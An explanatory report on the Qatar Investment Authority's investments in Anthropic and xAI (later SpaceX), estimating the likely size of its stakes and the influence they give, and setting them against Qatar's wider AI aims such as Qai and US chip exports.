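# The Qatar Investment Authority's stakes in Anthropic and xAI, and Qatar's aims in AI

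## What has the Qatar Investment Authority bought in Anthropic and xAI?

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) is Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that invests the country's income from natural gas. Since late 2024 it has invested in two frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable general AI models. Anthropic, based in San Francisco, makes the Claude models, and xAI, founded by Elon Musk, makes the Grok models. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, took over xAI in February 2026 and went public on the Nasdaq stock exchange in June. Anthropic listed there in November. The share sales QIA joined are well documented, but no known public source gives what it paid for its stake in either company or what percentage it owns.

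Qatar set up the fund in 2005 to manage its revenue from liquefied natural gas. According to Bloomberg's *Qatar’s Wealth Fund QIA Plans to Back More AI Startups* (2025), QIA soon became known for buying trophy assets, including the department store Harrods and stakes in Credit Suisse and the London Stock Exchange. In 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, QIA began backing venture capital firms and investing directly in start-ups. By September 2025 it had $524 billion in assets and a technology, media and telecommunications team of about 30 people. The team had been doing 10 to 15 deals a year and planned to do more. In mid-2026 Darasha, writing for the news service Zawya, put the fund's assets at more than $580 billion.

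QIA bought most of its stakes in the two companies in funding rounds. A private company that needs money creates new shares and sells them to a group of investors, in successive rounds that are usually lettered (Series A, Series B and so on). One or more lead investors agree on a price with the company, and others join. The price implies a value for the whole company. The post-money valuation is that value just after the round, including the new money. An investor's share of the company from that round is the amount it paid divided by the post-money valuation. Each later round creates more shares, so an investor that doesn't take part is diluted, meaning it ends up with a smaller fraction of a (usually) more valuable company.

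### Anthropic, from Series F to the stock market

QIA first appears among Anthropic's investors in the Series F round of September 2025, which raised $13 billion at a post-money valuation of $183 billion. The investment firm ICONIQ led the round, Fidelity and Lightspeed co-led it, and Anthropic named 19 other "significant investors", including QIA. QIA was the only Gulf fund among the 22, and Bloomberg noted that Middle Eastern funds had taken no part in Anthropic's earlier rounds. Anthropic called all 19 "significant" and listed them in roughly alphabetical order, so the list doesn't show whether QIA invested more or less than the others.

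Anthropic raised $30 billion in its Series G round in February 2026, at a valuation of $380 billion. KSL's *From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, a list of 15 key backers that Reuters compiled in October 2026, names GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, as one of the round's leaders but does not include QIA. On 28 May 2026 QIA (2026) announced that it had "increased its investment" through Series H, a $65 billion round at a valuation of $965 billion. It described this as its third consecutive round, so by its own account it also took part in Series G. The statement gives the total raised, the valuation and the lead investors, but not the amount QIA invested.

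QIA bought at three prices in under nine months, and the last valuation was more than five times the first. Any guess about its stake depends on how much it invested in each round, because a dollar bought far more of the company in Series F than in Series H.

Anthropic then sold shares to the public for the first time in November. Anthropic (2026) reported a sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, with trading starting on 19 November. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Arab News' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The shares closed their first day at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026), and fell to $88.91 the next day.

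QIA may have bought more Anthropic shares in the public offering, but the banks running the sale allot shares to investors and normally publish no list of who got them. QIA did not buy in the private sale alongside the offering, in which Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares to seven companies that make chips or memory or provide computing: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC.

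Existing shareholders sold about 23.6 million shares, worth just under $2 billion. Anthropic did not name the sellers when it announced that the sale had closed, but the prospectus, the legal document that accompanies a flotation, identifies them. No known report lists QIA among them. Even if QIA had sold all of those shares, they would amount to only about 0.13% of the company at the offer price. GIC has said publicly that it will stay invested, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026), but QIA has made no comparable statement.

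### xAI, and how its shares became SpaceX shares

Before xAI's fundraising, QIA had already backed two of Musk's other companies, the brain implant company Neuralink and the social network X, which was called Twitter when Musk bought it in 2022. Musk's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in May of that year put the commitment of Qatar Holding, a QIA subsidiary, at $375 million. xAI took over X on 28 March 2025, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of its prospectus. If QIA still held its X shares then, some of its xAI holding came from its investment in a social network rather than from a decision to invest in AI.

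Its first direct investment in xAI was in late 2024, when it joined a $6 billion round.

On 19 September 2025, Bloomberg's *Musk’s XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported a round of more than $10 billion with QIA among the investors, citing one unnamed person who knew of the deal. Musk denied at the time that xAI was raising money. Ten days later, Bloomberg's *Blue Owl, xAI Bets Boost Qatar Fund’s $500 Billion US Pledge* (2025) stated QIA's participation as fact, without visible new evidence.

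In January 2026 xAI itself announced that it had completed a $20 billion Series E and named QIA as an investor. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) added that the round had been in preparation for months. The September money may therefore have been a separate purchase or an early part of this round, so adding up QIA's rounds risks counting the same money twice. xAI did not say how much of the $20 billion was equity (payment for shares) and how much was debt (loans), or what any investor put in. QIA certainly took part in the round, but it is only likely that all of its money went into shares.

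On 2 February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI and paid entirely in its own shares, so QIA's xAI shares became SpaceX shares. The Next Web (2026) reported that the deal valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, which gave xAI's owners as a group roughly a fifth of the combined company. An investor with 1% of xAI therefore received about 0.2% of the combined company, which also launches rockets and runs the Starlink satellite network. In May SpaceX split each share into five, which increased the number of shares QIA held but did not change their total value.

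SpaceX listed on 12 June 2026 and raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Shares were priced at $135 each, and EnterpriseAM, a Middle Eastern business newsletter, put the company's value at nearly $1.8 trillion. QIA may have bought more shares in the listing. Two days earlier, Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Draws Billions in Orders From Middle East Funds* (2026) cited unnamed people who thought QIA "likely to make a significant commitment". EnterpriseAM, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, said that QIA had already placed a big order. Investors asked for more than $250 billion of shares in a $75 billion sale, so most of them must have received much less than they wanted, and it is not known how much QIA received, if any.

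The listing gave QIA's earlier investment in xAI a daily market price and set a timetable for selling it. Under the terms SpaceX set out on 3 June, holders of existing shares could not sell at first. Musk agreed not to sell for 366 days, and several other shareholders agreed to restrictions that run into the second half of 2027. For everyone else, the restrictions lift in stages over 180 days. By early December 2026, a holder on the 180-day terms could have sold at least 83% of its existing shares, with the rest free to sell from about 8 December. It is not known which terms apply to QIA or whether it has sold any shares.

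| Date | Share sale | Amount raised | Company's value | Evidence that QIA took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Anthropic, Series F | $13 billion | $183 billion | Anthropic named it |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion | QIA's own statement |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion | QIA's own statement |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, flotation | $119.5 billion, including the private sale | $1.5 trillion | None |
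| Late 2024 | xAI | $6 billion | – | Bloomberg |
| September 2025 | xAI | Over $10 billion | $200 billion | Bloomberg, from one unnamed person; Musk denied that xAI was raising money |
| January 2026 | xAI, Series E | $20 billion, split between shares and debt unknown | – | xAI named it |
| June 2026 | SpaceX, flotation | $75 billion | Nearly $1.8 trillion | Bloomberg, from unnamed people, on a likely order |

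### How large could the stakes be?

QIA's description of how it invests is the best starting point for estimating its stakes. It takes less than 15% of a start-up and typically invests about $100 million in a deal, sometimes as little as $25 million, Bloomberg reported. Those deals were smaller than its earlier ones. In 2023 it made an investment in the software company Databricks that Mohammed Al-Hardan, its head of technology investment, called a "significant check". The same year it invested in Builder.ai, a British start-up that later collapsed after investors discovered that its former chief executive had allegedly inflated its sales.

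The following figures are only illustrative. If QIA put its typical $100 million into Anthropic's Series F, it would have bought about 0.055% of the company at the $183 billion valuation. An investment of $1 billion would have bought about 0.55%. Series G investors then received 7.9% of Anthropic and Series H investors another 6.7%, which would have diluted the 0.055% stake to about 0.047% if QIA had bought nothing more. But QIA did buy more. If it invested $100 million in each of the three rounds, it would have held about 0.08% after Series H, or about 0.8% if it invested $1 billion in each. The flotation reduced these percentages further.

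QIA probably invested more in Anthropic than it does in a typical deal. Series F averaged nearly $600 million for each of the 22 investors that Anthropic named. The lead investors will have put in more than that and many others less, but $100 million would have been a small share by comparison. QIA's new chief executive, Mohammed Al-Sowaidi, was also steering the fund toward bigger deals at the time. An investment of several hundred million dollars in a round seems plausible, though nothing in the record confirms it.

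The same calculation gives smaller percentages for xAI. A hypothetical $100 million investment at the reported $200 billion valuation would have bought 0.05% of xAI, which the merger would have converted into about 0.01% of SpaceX, or slightly less after dilution. Norway's wealth fund held 0.05% of SpaceX at the end of June 2026, and The Straits Times' *Norway’s wealth fund holds US$1.2 billion stake in SpaceX* (2026) put that stake's value at $1.22 billion. At that valuation, 0.01% would be worth roughly $240 million.

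Disclosure law supplies a ceiling, but a high one. A company going public in the United States must list every holder of more than 5% of any class of its voting shares. Among Anthropic's large outside holders, Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, found Amazon at 14.6% and Google at 13.4% in the final prospectus, and does not mention QIA. If QIA is indeed missing from the list, it holds less than 5% of the ordinary voting shares. (Anthropic also has a class of shares without votes, mainly for business partners, which the rule does not cover.)

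The sizes of the rounds suggest that QIA owns much less than 5% of Anthropic. To own 5% after Series H, it would have had to invest about $6 billion in each of the three rounds, and $6 billion is nearly half of the Series F, which it did not lead.

The SpaceX filings narrow the possible size of QIA's stake a little further. The largest position they disclosed after Musk's own was the 4% that Antonio Gracias controls through his firm Valor Equity Partners, according to Bloomberg's *Gracias’ Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026). QIA must therefore have held no more than 4% before the flotation. If SpaceX did not list QIA at all, the limit was 5% of the Class A shares, the class that SpaceX sold to the public. That is about 340 million shares, or 2.7% of the whole company, worth some $46 billion at the offer price. This is several hundred times QIA's typical deal, so even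 the lower limit leaves a very wide range of possible stakes.

Better figures sometimes emerge once a company is listed, because large investment managers must report their US-listed shares to the SEC every quarter on Form 13F. Two months after SpaceX's debut, Caixin's *主权基金集中现身SpaceX股东名单 持仓规模首次曝光* (2026) described how these reports were revealing previously undisclosed stakes that big institutions had built in private rounds. For example, *PIF holds $26.3bn stake in SpaceX as of end of June* (Gad, 2026) reported that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owned more than 154 million SpaceX shares. No such figure has come to light for QIA. The fund files separate notices only when it holds 5% or more of a US-listed company, and PortfolioSavvy's *Significant Ownership of Qatar Investment Authority* lists several, including one for 5.5% of the power company Vistra. The first 13F reports to cover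 Anthropic will show holdings at the end of December 2026 and are due by mid-February 2027.

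## How do Qatari officials explain the investments, and what does Qatar want from AI?

Qatari officials explain the Anthropic stake mainly as an investment that should make money, and they have said very little about xAI. Qatar's other aims in AI are good standing with the United States, and computing power and expertise at home. But officials connect those aims to other projects: a pledge to invest $500 billion in the US over ten years, and Qai, a national AI company that QIA owns.

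### The financial case

Mohammed Al-Hardan, QIA's head of technology investment, gave the fullest explanation in a Bloomberg interview published in September 2025, the day after Anthropic named the fund as an investor. He said that Anthropic had "definitely found its niche in the enterprise", meaning sales to businesses. Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025) cited an unnamed person familiar with the deal, who said that QIA saw Anthropic as a leader in business AI and in writing code. More broadly, the same person said, QIA regards large language models, the kind of system behind Claude and Grok, as infrastructure on which other companies will build their products, much as they build on mobile networks or cloud computing. If that view is right, an investor can profit from AI in many industries without guessing which applications will succeed.

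Al-Hardan also expected the model developers, which were losing money as they raced to build their businesses, to "evolve differently" and each find its own way to make a profit. This would help to explain why QIA owns shares in two rivals. If one developer ends up with the whole market, at least one of QIA's stakes will do badly, but developers that sell different things to different customers could all do well. Al-Hardan did not draw that conclusion in the published interview, though it follows fairly directly from what he said.

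He described QIA's freedom to choose as a "luxury" that other funds lack. Its wide mandate lets it buy into a company early or just before it lists, and invest in chips, media and China. He also acknowledged the risks, saying that many AI companies were "still not mature", a few months after the collapse of Builder.ai, which QIA had backed.

In January 2026 QIA's chief executive, Mohammed Al-Sowaidi, was more cautious. He told Bloomberg at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the fund worried about "short-term heat" in AI, meaning businesses that trade on momentum without building anything of lasting value (*Qatar Wealth Fund CEO Signals Nuanced Approach to AI Investments*, 2026). He argued that after a company has been building its business for five or six years, investors should be able to judge its potential revenue, how well customers are using its products and whether those products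 raise productivity. He said QIA would invest more in companies that could show this.

Anthropic roughly meets that test. It was about five years old when QIA bought more shares in February 2026, and by May its run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $47 billion, according to QIA. xAI meets the test less clearly. Musk founded it in 2023, and QIA joined its $20 billion funding round the same month Al-Sowaidi set out the test.

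QIA's investment in SambaNova, which makes chips and systems for running AI models, also fits poorly with Al-Sowaidi's warning. QIA invested in February 2026 and again in July, and between the two rounds the company's valuation rose from $2 billion to $11 billion, according to Gulf Times' *QIA participates in SambaNova's $1bn Series E funding round* (2026). Such a fast rise looks a lot like overheating, even though QIA justified the purchase by citing SambaNova's technology and its capacity to produce long-term value. The warning seems to have changed how QIA talks about AI investments more than which ones it makes.

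When QIA announced its third investment in Anthropic in May 2026, it described itself as a source of "patient capital", money whose owner can wait many years for a return. It praised Anthropic's position in AI agents and code generation and the abilities of its latest models. It quoted no official and gave no reasons specific to Qatar.

QIA's other AI investments follow the same commercial logic and are spread across the industry. They include the software company Databricks, a $3 billion data centre venture with the American investment firm Blue Owl Capital, and smaller companies such as Cresta, which automates customer service. In September 2026 the fund also invested in the chip company Positron AI, as the state news agency QNA reported in *Qatar Investment Authority Invests in Positron AI's Series C Financing*. Al-Sowaidi said at Davos that QIA would focus on sectors such as financial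 services and industry, where he expected AI to raise productivity most.

Much less is known about QIA's reasons for investing in xAI. Al-Sowaidi mentioned xAI at Davos among the companies QIA had backed, but no Qatari official is known to have explained the investment in detail. DealStreetAsia's *QIA, others back xAI in $20b upsized Series E funding round* lists QIA among the participants without any comment from the fund. The only specific reason on record comes from Bloomberg, which reported that Musk's access to data from his social network and from Tesla, his car company, helped draw QIA to xAI in late 2024. Developers train models on large amounts of data, and rivals can't easily get Musk's. This motive is plausible, but Bloomberg didn't attribute it to any official, and QIA's earlier investments in Musk's companies may have mattered just as much.

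A state fund has good reason to present its purchases as commercial whatever its other motives, since governments look harder at foreign money that comes with political aims. Sara Bazoobandi, who studies Middle Eastern funds at the German Institute for Global and Area Studies, told Bloomberg that QIA had entered technology and AI for strategic reasons and to avoid "falling behind" its better-known Gulf neighbours. Still, the financial case is strong, because Anthropic's valuation rose so fast that a fund that cared only about returns would have wanted the shares.

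### The $500 billion pledge and the war

During President Donald Trump's visit to the Middle East in May 2025, Qatar pledged that QIA would invest an additional $500 billion in the United States over the next decade, nearly as much as the fund's total assets at the time.

In September 2025 Bloomberg presented the Anthropic, xAI and Blue Owl deals together as signs that QIA was quickly following through on the pledge to invest $500 billion in the US. All three companies are American, so money put into them would ordinarily count as US investment. QIA's contribution is public only for Blue Owl, at about $1 billion of equity. Even if QIA had invested $1 billion in each of Anthropic's three rounds, ten times its typical deal, the total would be 0.6% of the pledge. Qatar can use stakes in famous AI companies to advertise its commitment, but most of the money will have to go elsewhere.

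Al-Sowaidi defends even the pledge on financial grounds. At Davos he said that the US accounts for about 30% of the world's economic output but roughly 60% of what a global investor can buy, so a long-term fund needs to invest heavily there. He also said that the pledge was on schedule and that QIA might well exceed it.

This reasoning makes sense for an investor, but it doesn't explain why Qatar announced a round-number pledge during a presidential visit. The circumstances point to a diplomatic purpose more clearly than Al-Sowaidi's remarks do. Qatar is a small state that hosts the largest American military base in the region, and the pledge came alongside an economic agreement that the US government valued at $1.2 trillion or more.

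The pledge also depends on gas revenue. Without new income, QIA could reach $50 billion a year only by reinvesting its gains or selling assets in other countries, because that sum is more than 8% of everything it owns. Qatar is expanding its production of liquefied natural gas (LNG) and expects its revenue to grow. In October 2026, at an event in Doha organised by CNN and Media City Qatar, Al-Sowaidi said that QIA was preparing to put more capital into the US in line with the expected growth in LNG revenue (Varghese, 2026, *QIA maintains investment pace, looks at long-term opportunities, says CEO*). The fund also plans to expand its New York office to between 40 and 45 people within three years.

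By then the regional war of 2026 had made that growth uncertain. Al-Sowaidi acknowledged that a prolonged conflict could raise risks across financial markets and affect inflation, logistics and infrastructure, but said the war had not changed the pace of QIA's investments. The fund's announcements are consistent with his statement, as it bought into Anthropic in May, SambaNova in July and Positron in September.

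An unchanged pace of investment is weak evidence about the state's income, though, because QIA can keep buying for some time out of its existing assets and their returns, even if gas revenue falls sharply. Varghese's account of the event includes no figure for the gas revenue Qatar had lost to the war, so it doesn't show how much strain the pledge is under.

If revenue fell for a long time, the government would have less new money to give QIA and might also need to draw on what the fund already has. Al-Sowaidi said in Doha that the fund's purpose is to preserve wealth for future generations, but that it keeps reserves and safety margins so that it can also meet the needs of current generations "when necessary". Shares in listed companies would be among the easier assets to sell. These have included SpaceX and Anthropic since their 2026 flotations, though QIA would have to wait for any restrictions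 on selling its shares to lift.

### Qai and the domestic programme

Qatar's national AI strategy dates from 2019, before Anthropic or xAI existed. Its six pillars are education, access to data, employment, business, research and ethics. The Qatar Computing Research Institute in Doha, which drew up the blueprint for the strategy, later developed Fanar, a family of language models built for Arabic.

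The leading developers train their models mostly on English, and Fanar is meant to serve Arabic speakers better. Gulf Times' *AI and cultural identity* (2026) reported the view that the real challenge is now to make sure that technology understands the communities it serves, rather than to acquire the latest technology. Qatar can also build on foreign models without owning a stake in their developers. One early version of Fanar, Fanar Prime, extends Gemma 2, which Google released for anyone to download.

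Qai, launched in December 2025, is much more commercial. In *Qatar launches Qai to power its global AI ambitions*, Qatar's Government Communications Office described a national company that would develop, operate and invest in AI infrastructure and systems in Qatar and abroad. Qai is also supposed to give governments, companies and researchers access to powerful computers and tools for using AI. The office did not list training a rival to Claude or Grok among the company's tasks. It tied Qai to Qatar National Vision 2030, the country's long-term plan to make its economy less dependent on gas.

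Qai is a subsidiary of QIA, so the fund that holds the Anthropic and SpaceX shares is also responsible for building AI capability in Qatar. Brookfield (2025), a Canadian-founded asset manager with more than $1 trillion under management, announced a $20 billion joint venture with Qai on 9 December. Al-Sowaidi said at the time that the venture would advance the National Vision and help build "a diversified, innovation-based economy". In the interviews described above, neither he nor Al-Hardan spoke about Anthropic or xAI in those terms.

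The $20 billion is the planned size of the venture. Brookfield and Qai agreed to contribute money and expertise, but they did not say how much each would pay, or where and when they would build. Their original plan included an "Integrated Compute center" in Qatar to widen the region's access to computing power, and also allowed for projects in other countries.

Eleven months later, the venture's most prominent project was in the north of England. The Peninsula's *Qai builds strong global AI partnerships through major UK data centre project* (2026) called a planned data centre at Drax Power Station a major initiative under the joint venture, and MEED's *Qatar's Qai backs UK's Drax data centre project* (2026) reported that the venture would provide capital. Drax signed its agreement with Brookfield and Radiant, Brookfield's AI infrastructure business, so Qai's role appears to be mainly financial.

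A summary of Drax's *Strategic partnership for GW-scale data centre* describes a first phase of up to 100 megawatts, with operations to start in early 2028, and an eventual capacity of more than a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Brookfield estimates that the whole site could cost over £20 billion, more than the venture's entire $20 billion. Even the first phase still needs planning and network approvals, tenants and final investment decisions. Drax's *Enabling the UK's digital future* describes what the site could become "if constructed in full".

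Inside Qatar, Qai has started on a smaller scale. In October 2026 it was installing AI chips in an existing data centre run by MEEZA, a Qatari IT company, according to Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026). Qai called this an initial deployment and did not give the number of chips. Its chief operating officer, Saad Sabah al-Kuwari, said that MEEZA had enabled Qai to install "the most advanced chipset compatible with the data centre infrastructure", which suggests that the building limited the choice of chip. The arrangement still lets Qatari businesses use AI on data that stays in the country and under its laws.

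Technical Review Middle East's *Qatar's cloud and AI capacity grows with QAR 444mn MEEZA deal* reports that in December 2026 MEEZA leased 3.6 megawatts of capacity to an unnamed global cloud company for 444 million riyals (about $122 million), and calls the deal a notable milestone for Qatar. The first phase at Drax would have nearly 28 times that capacity. No known report describes a finished site of the Brookfield venture, in Qatar or elsewhere.

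### Do the stakes bring Qatar models, chips or staff?

No known document links QIA's investment in Anthropic or xAI to anything the companies would supply to Qatar. QIA's May 2026 statement on Anthropic does not mention special access to Claude, an office in Doha or training for Qatari engineers. The nearest thing to a link is the government's promise, when it launched Qai, that the new company would benefit from QIA's "global network". That could mean introductions to companies in which the fund owns shares, but the government named none.

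Qatar has also sought AI skills from other partners, through arrangements that do not require QIA to own part of Anthropic or xAI. Qai held its first hackathon in November 2026 with Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, according to Gulf Times' *Qai, Hugging Face partner to nurture Qatar AI talent via inaugural hackathon* (2026). Two months earlier, Invest Qatar, the country's investment promotion agency, had agreed to work with the Silicon Valley company Brain Co on widening the use of AI, according to Gulf Times' *Invest Qatar deal to build home-grown AI expertise* (2026).

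Qatar's supply of chips depends on US approval. On 23 November 2026 the US government agreed to allow exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, including up to 100,000 for Qai. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) presents the agreement as a successor to the economic deal of May 2025, which it notes included direct investment in the United States. It does not mention QIA, Anthropic or xAI.

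Public evidence suggests that if the two stakes helped Qatar get chips, they did so as a small part of its overall investment in the US, not through a promise by either company. Private terms may exist, since investors rarely publish their agreements with start-ups.

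## Do the stakes give Qatar any influence over the companies?

The stakes give Qatar almost no formal power. The founders and a trust control Anthropic, Musk controls SpaceX, and no public record shows that QIA has a board seat or special rights at either company. Informal influence is harder to rule out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted to staff in 2025 that the prospect of more Gulf money could make it harder for the company to refuse Gulf governments' requests. Nothing public suggests that Qatar has used such influence, and Anthropic now has many other ways to raise money.

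### Votes at Anthropic

A share normally gives its owner a claim on the company's profits and a vote in its decisions. Anthropic largely separated these two rights when it went public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders and the founders, among others | Yes | Together, 49.9% of the general vote |
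| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The general vote settles most shareholder questions and elects three of the seven directors, as Zinner found in the final prospectus. The founders' single share outweighs all the Class A shares combined. Anthropic warned buyers that Class A holders generally can't change the result of any vote "regardless of how they vote", according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

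The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors. Anthropic created it to keep the company to its stated public purpose, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. They choose their own successors. Four of the five trustee seats are filled: Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so their power lies mainly in picking directors (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). An investor who wanted to steer Anthropic would have to persuade the founders or the trustees, because owning shares gives it no power to force either group.

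No known document shows which class of shares QIA holds. It probably holds Class A, because it invested as a financial backer rather than a business partner. If it holds Class N, it has no general vote. A holder of 0.5% of the Class A shares would have 0.5% of 49.9%, or about 0.25%, of the general vote. A holder of 0.5% of the whole company, all in Class A, would have roughly 0.37%, because Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own charitable fund hold about a third of Anthropic, apparently all in Class N.

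Class A holders would have more say in two cases. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote their special share, its votes generally follow the split among Class A holders. The special share disappears if the company that holds it includes fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. In both cases the Class A shares would decide the general vote, and a holder of 0.5% of them would count for 0.5% of that vote instead of 0.25%. The trust would still elect four of the seven directors.

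In June 2026, before the flotation, Fortune (2026) reported an argument that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust's role. Under the new structure, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In either case, a fund with well under 5% of the company would need many allies.

### Musk's control of SpaceX

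Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns xAI. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each Class A share carries one vote and each Class B share carries ten. Class B holders elect a majority of the board on their own, and Musk holds most of the Class B shares. According to the next draft, SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, he would hold about 82.4% of all votes after the flotation.

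QIA presumably holds Class A shares in SpaceX too. Based on the share counts used for the earlier ceiling, an investor whose Class A shares made up 1% of SpaceX would have only about 0.2% of the votes, and QIA may own far less than 1%. Its xAI shares may have given it more influence before the merger, but Musk controlled xAI as well.

### Board seats, private rights and CFIUS

A small investor can also gain influence by contract. It might negotiate a board seat, or an observer seat, which lets its representative attend board meetings without voting. It might also secure a right to information that other shareholders don't get. No public source reports that QIA has any of these at Anthropic, xAI or SpaceX.

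Anthropic published some of its contracts with the prospectus, including an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). An investors' rights agreement commonly entitles early backers to financial reports, usually until the company goes public and has to publish its accounts anyway. No special right for QIA appears in any known account of the two agreements. QIA could still have a private side letter, since companies need not publish contracts they consider immaterial.

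The published contracts give some outsiders leverage over Anthropic. Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, and other suppliers have rights that apply if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent on equipment. Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't mean any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. QIA has no known contract of this kind with either company.

US law gives QIA a good reason not to ask for one. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It can impose conditions on a deal or refer it to the president, who can block it. CFIUS has long reviewed deals that give a foreign investor control. A 2018 law, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, extended its authority to some smaller stakes in companies that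 deal in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A stake without control in such a company comes under CFIUS if it gives the foreign investor any of the following:

- a seat on the board, an observer seat or the right to nominate someone to either
- access to important technical information that isn't public (financial information doesn't count)
- a part in substantive decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting its shares

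SpaceX clearly deals in critical technologies, because the US controls exports of rockets. Anthropic and xAI very probably fall into one of the three categories too. But if QIA took none of these rights and no control, its purchases would fall outside CFIUS's authority, however much it paid. A passive stake therefore lets the company raise money and the fund buy shares without a security review.

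No CFIUS review of either stake is public. This is weak evidence that none took place, because the law requires the committee to keep its cases confidential and the companies involved rarely announce them.

### Anthropic's change of mind about Gulf money

Anthropic was once much warier of money from the Middle East. In early 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its large stake in Anthropic, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. A company owned by Abu Dhabi's Mubadala fund did buy some of the shares. But in its own fundraising, Anthropic had previously ignored Middle Eastern state funds, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025).

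In July 2025, about six weeks before Anthropic announced QIA's first investment, Amodei told staff in a memo obtained by WIRED that the company planned to seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He wrote that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest and that without it Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier. He accepted that the decision would probably enrich "dictators" and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it", but he thought it very hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

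The memo also says that Anthropic had pushed for a ban on big data centres in the Middle East because, without one, AI companies would gain an advantage by getting ever closer to Gulf governments. No ban was imposed, and Amodei believed that rivals were now willing to do their largest training runs in the Gulf. He wanted to reduce their advantage in a less objectionable way.

Amodei's solution was to accept only a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", so that the investors would gain no leverage. This is close to the line that CFIUS draws, and it deals with formal power. But Amodei wrote that an investor's implicit promise to join future rounds could still give it "some soft power" and make it "a bit harder to resist" requests such as building data centres in the region. He worried that Anthropic might not get the largest possible sums without agreeing to some of these requests.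 He proposed to find out how much it could raise without agreeing, and then to "hold firm if they ask".

This sort of influence can work even if nobody asks for anything. A company that hopes for another investment may decide not to publish a criticism or lobby against a chip deal. Outsiders would find this very hard to detect, because such decisions usually leave no trace.

An investor's soft power depends on how badly the company needs money and how easily it could get it elsewhere. QIA's position has weakened on both counts since the memo. By October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz, and it expected to net about $117 billion more from the flotation and the accompanying private sale. It will probably need outside money again, since it has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, mostly on computing, but it can now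 sell shares on the stock market or borrow. Those commitments are also larger than QIA's entire fund, so QIA could supply only a small part of what Anthropic needs. Gulf funds acting together would have more influence, though there is no sign that they coordinate their demands.

No comparable memo about xAI has surfaced. Heavy demand for SpaceX shares when the company went public put Musk in a strong position to turn down any investor who wanted something in return.

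### The critics' case

The fullest public criticism concerns Abu Dhabi's money rather than Qatar's. In June 2026, The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* contrasted Anthropic's acceptance of money from MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI investment firm, with a policy paper from May in which Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, said the investment made Anthropic's arguments against authoritarian governments look more like "a cynical policy position" than sincere conviction. Anthropic declined to comment.

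The Intercept's article does not mention Qatar, but part of its argument applies there. Qatar is also a hereditary monarchy without political parties, and in 2024 it abolished elections to its legislative council. Amodei's memo discussed Qatari and Emirati money together, and his remark about dictators covered both. But the article bases much of its case on MGX's chairman, who is also Abu Dhabi's intelligence chief, and on reports tying him to the surveillance of dissidents. It offers no such evidence about QIA.

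The charge is also mainly that Anthropic is being hypocritical in taking the money, which could be true even if its investors never affected a decision. The Intercept itself thought MGX's stake was probably small and its influence limited, because MGX had bought in late, in Series G and H. QIA bought in one round earlier, at a lower price, but its stake is probably small too.

Amodei tried to answer the hypocrisy charge in advance, arguing in the memo that it is consistent for a company to call for a rule that binds everyone and then, if the rule fails, reluctantly do what its competitors do. This is a reasonable defence of taking the money, especially as Anthropic had campaigned against Gulf data centres and chip exports, not against Gulf shareholders. But it doesn't answer the worry about soft power, which he had raised himself.

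### Has either company changed its behaviour?

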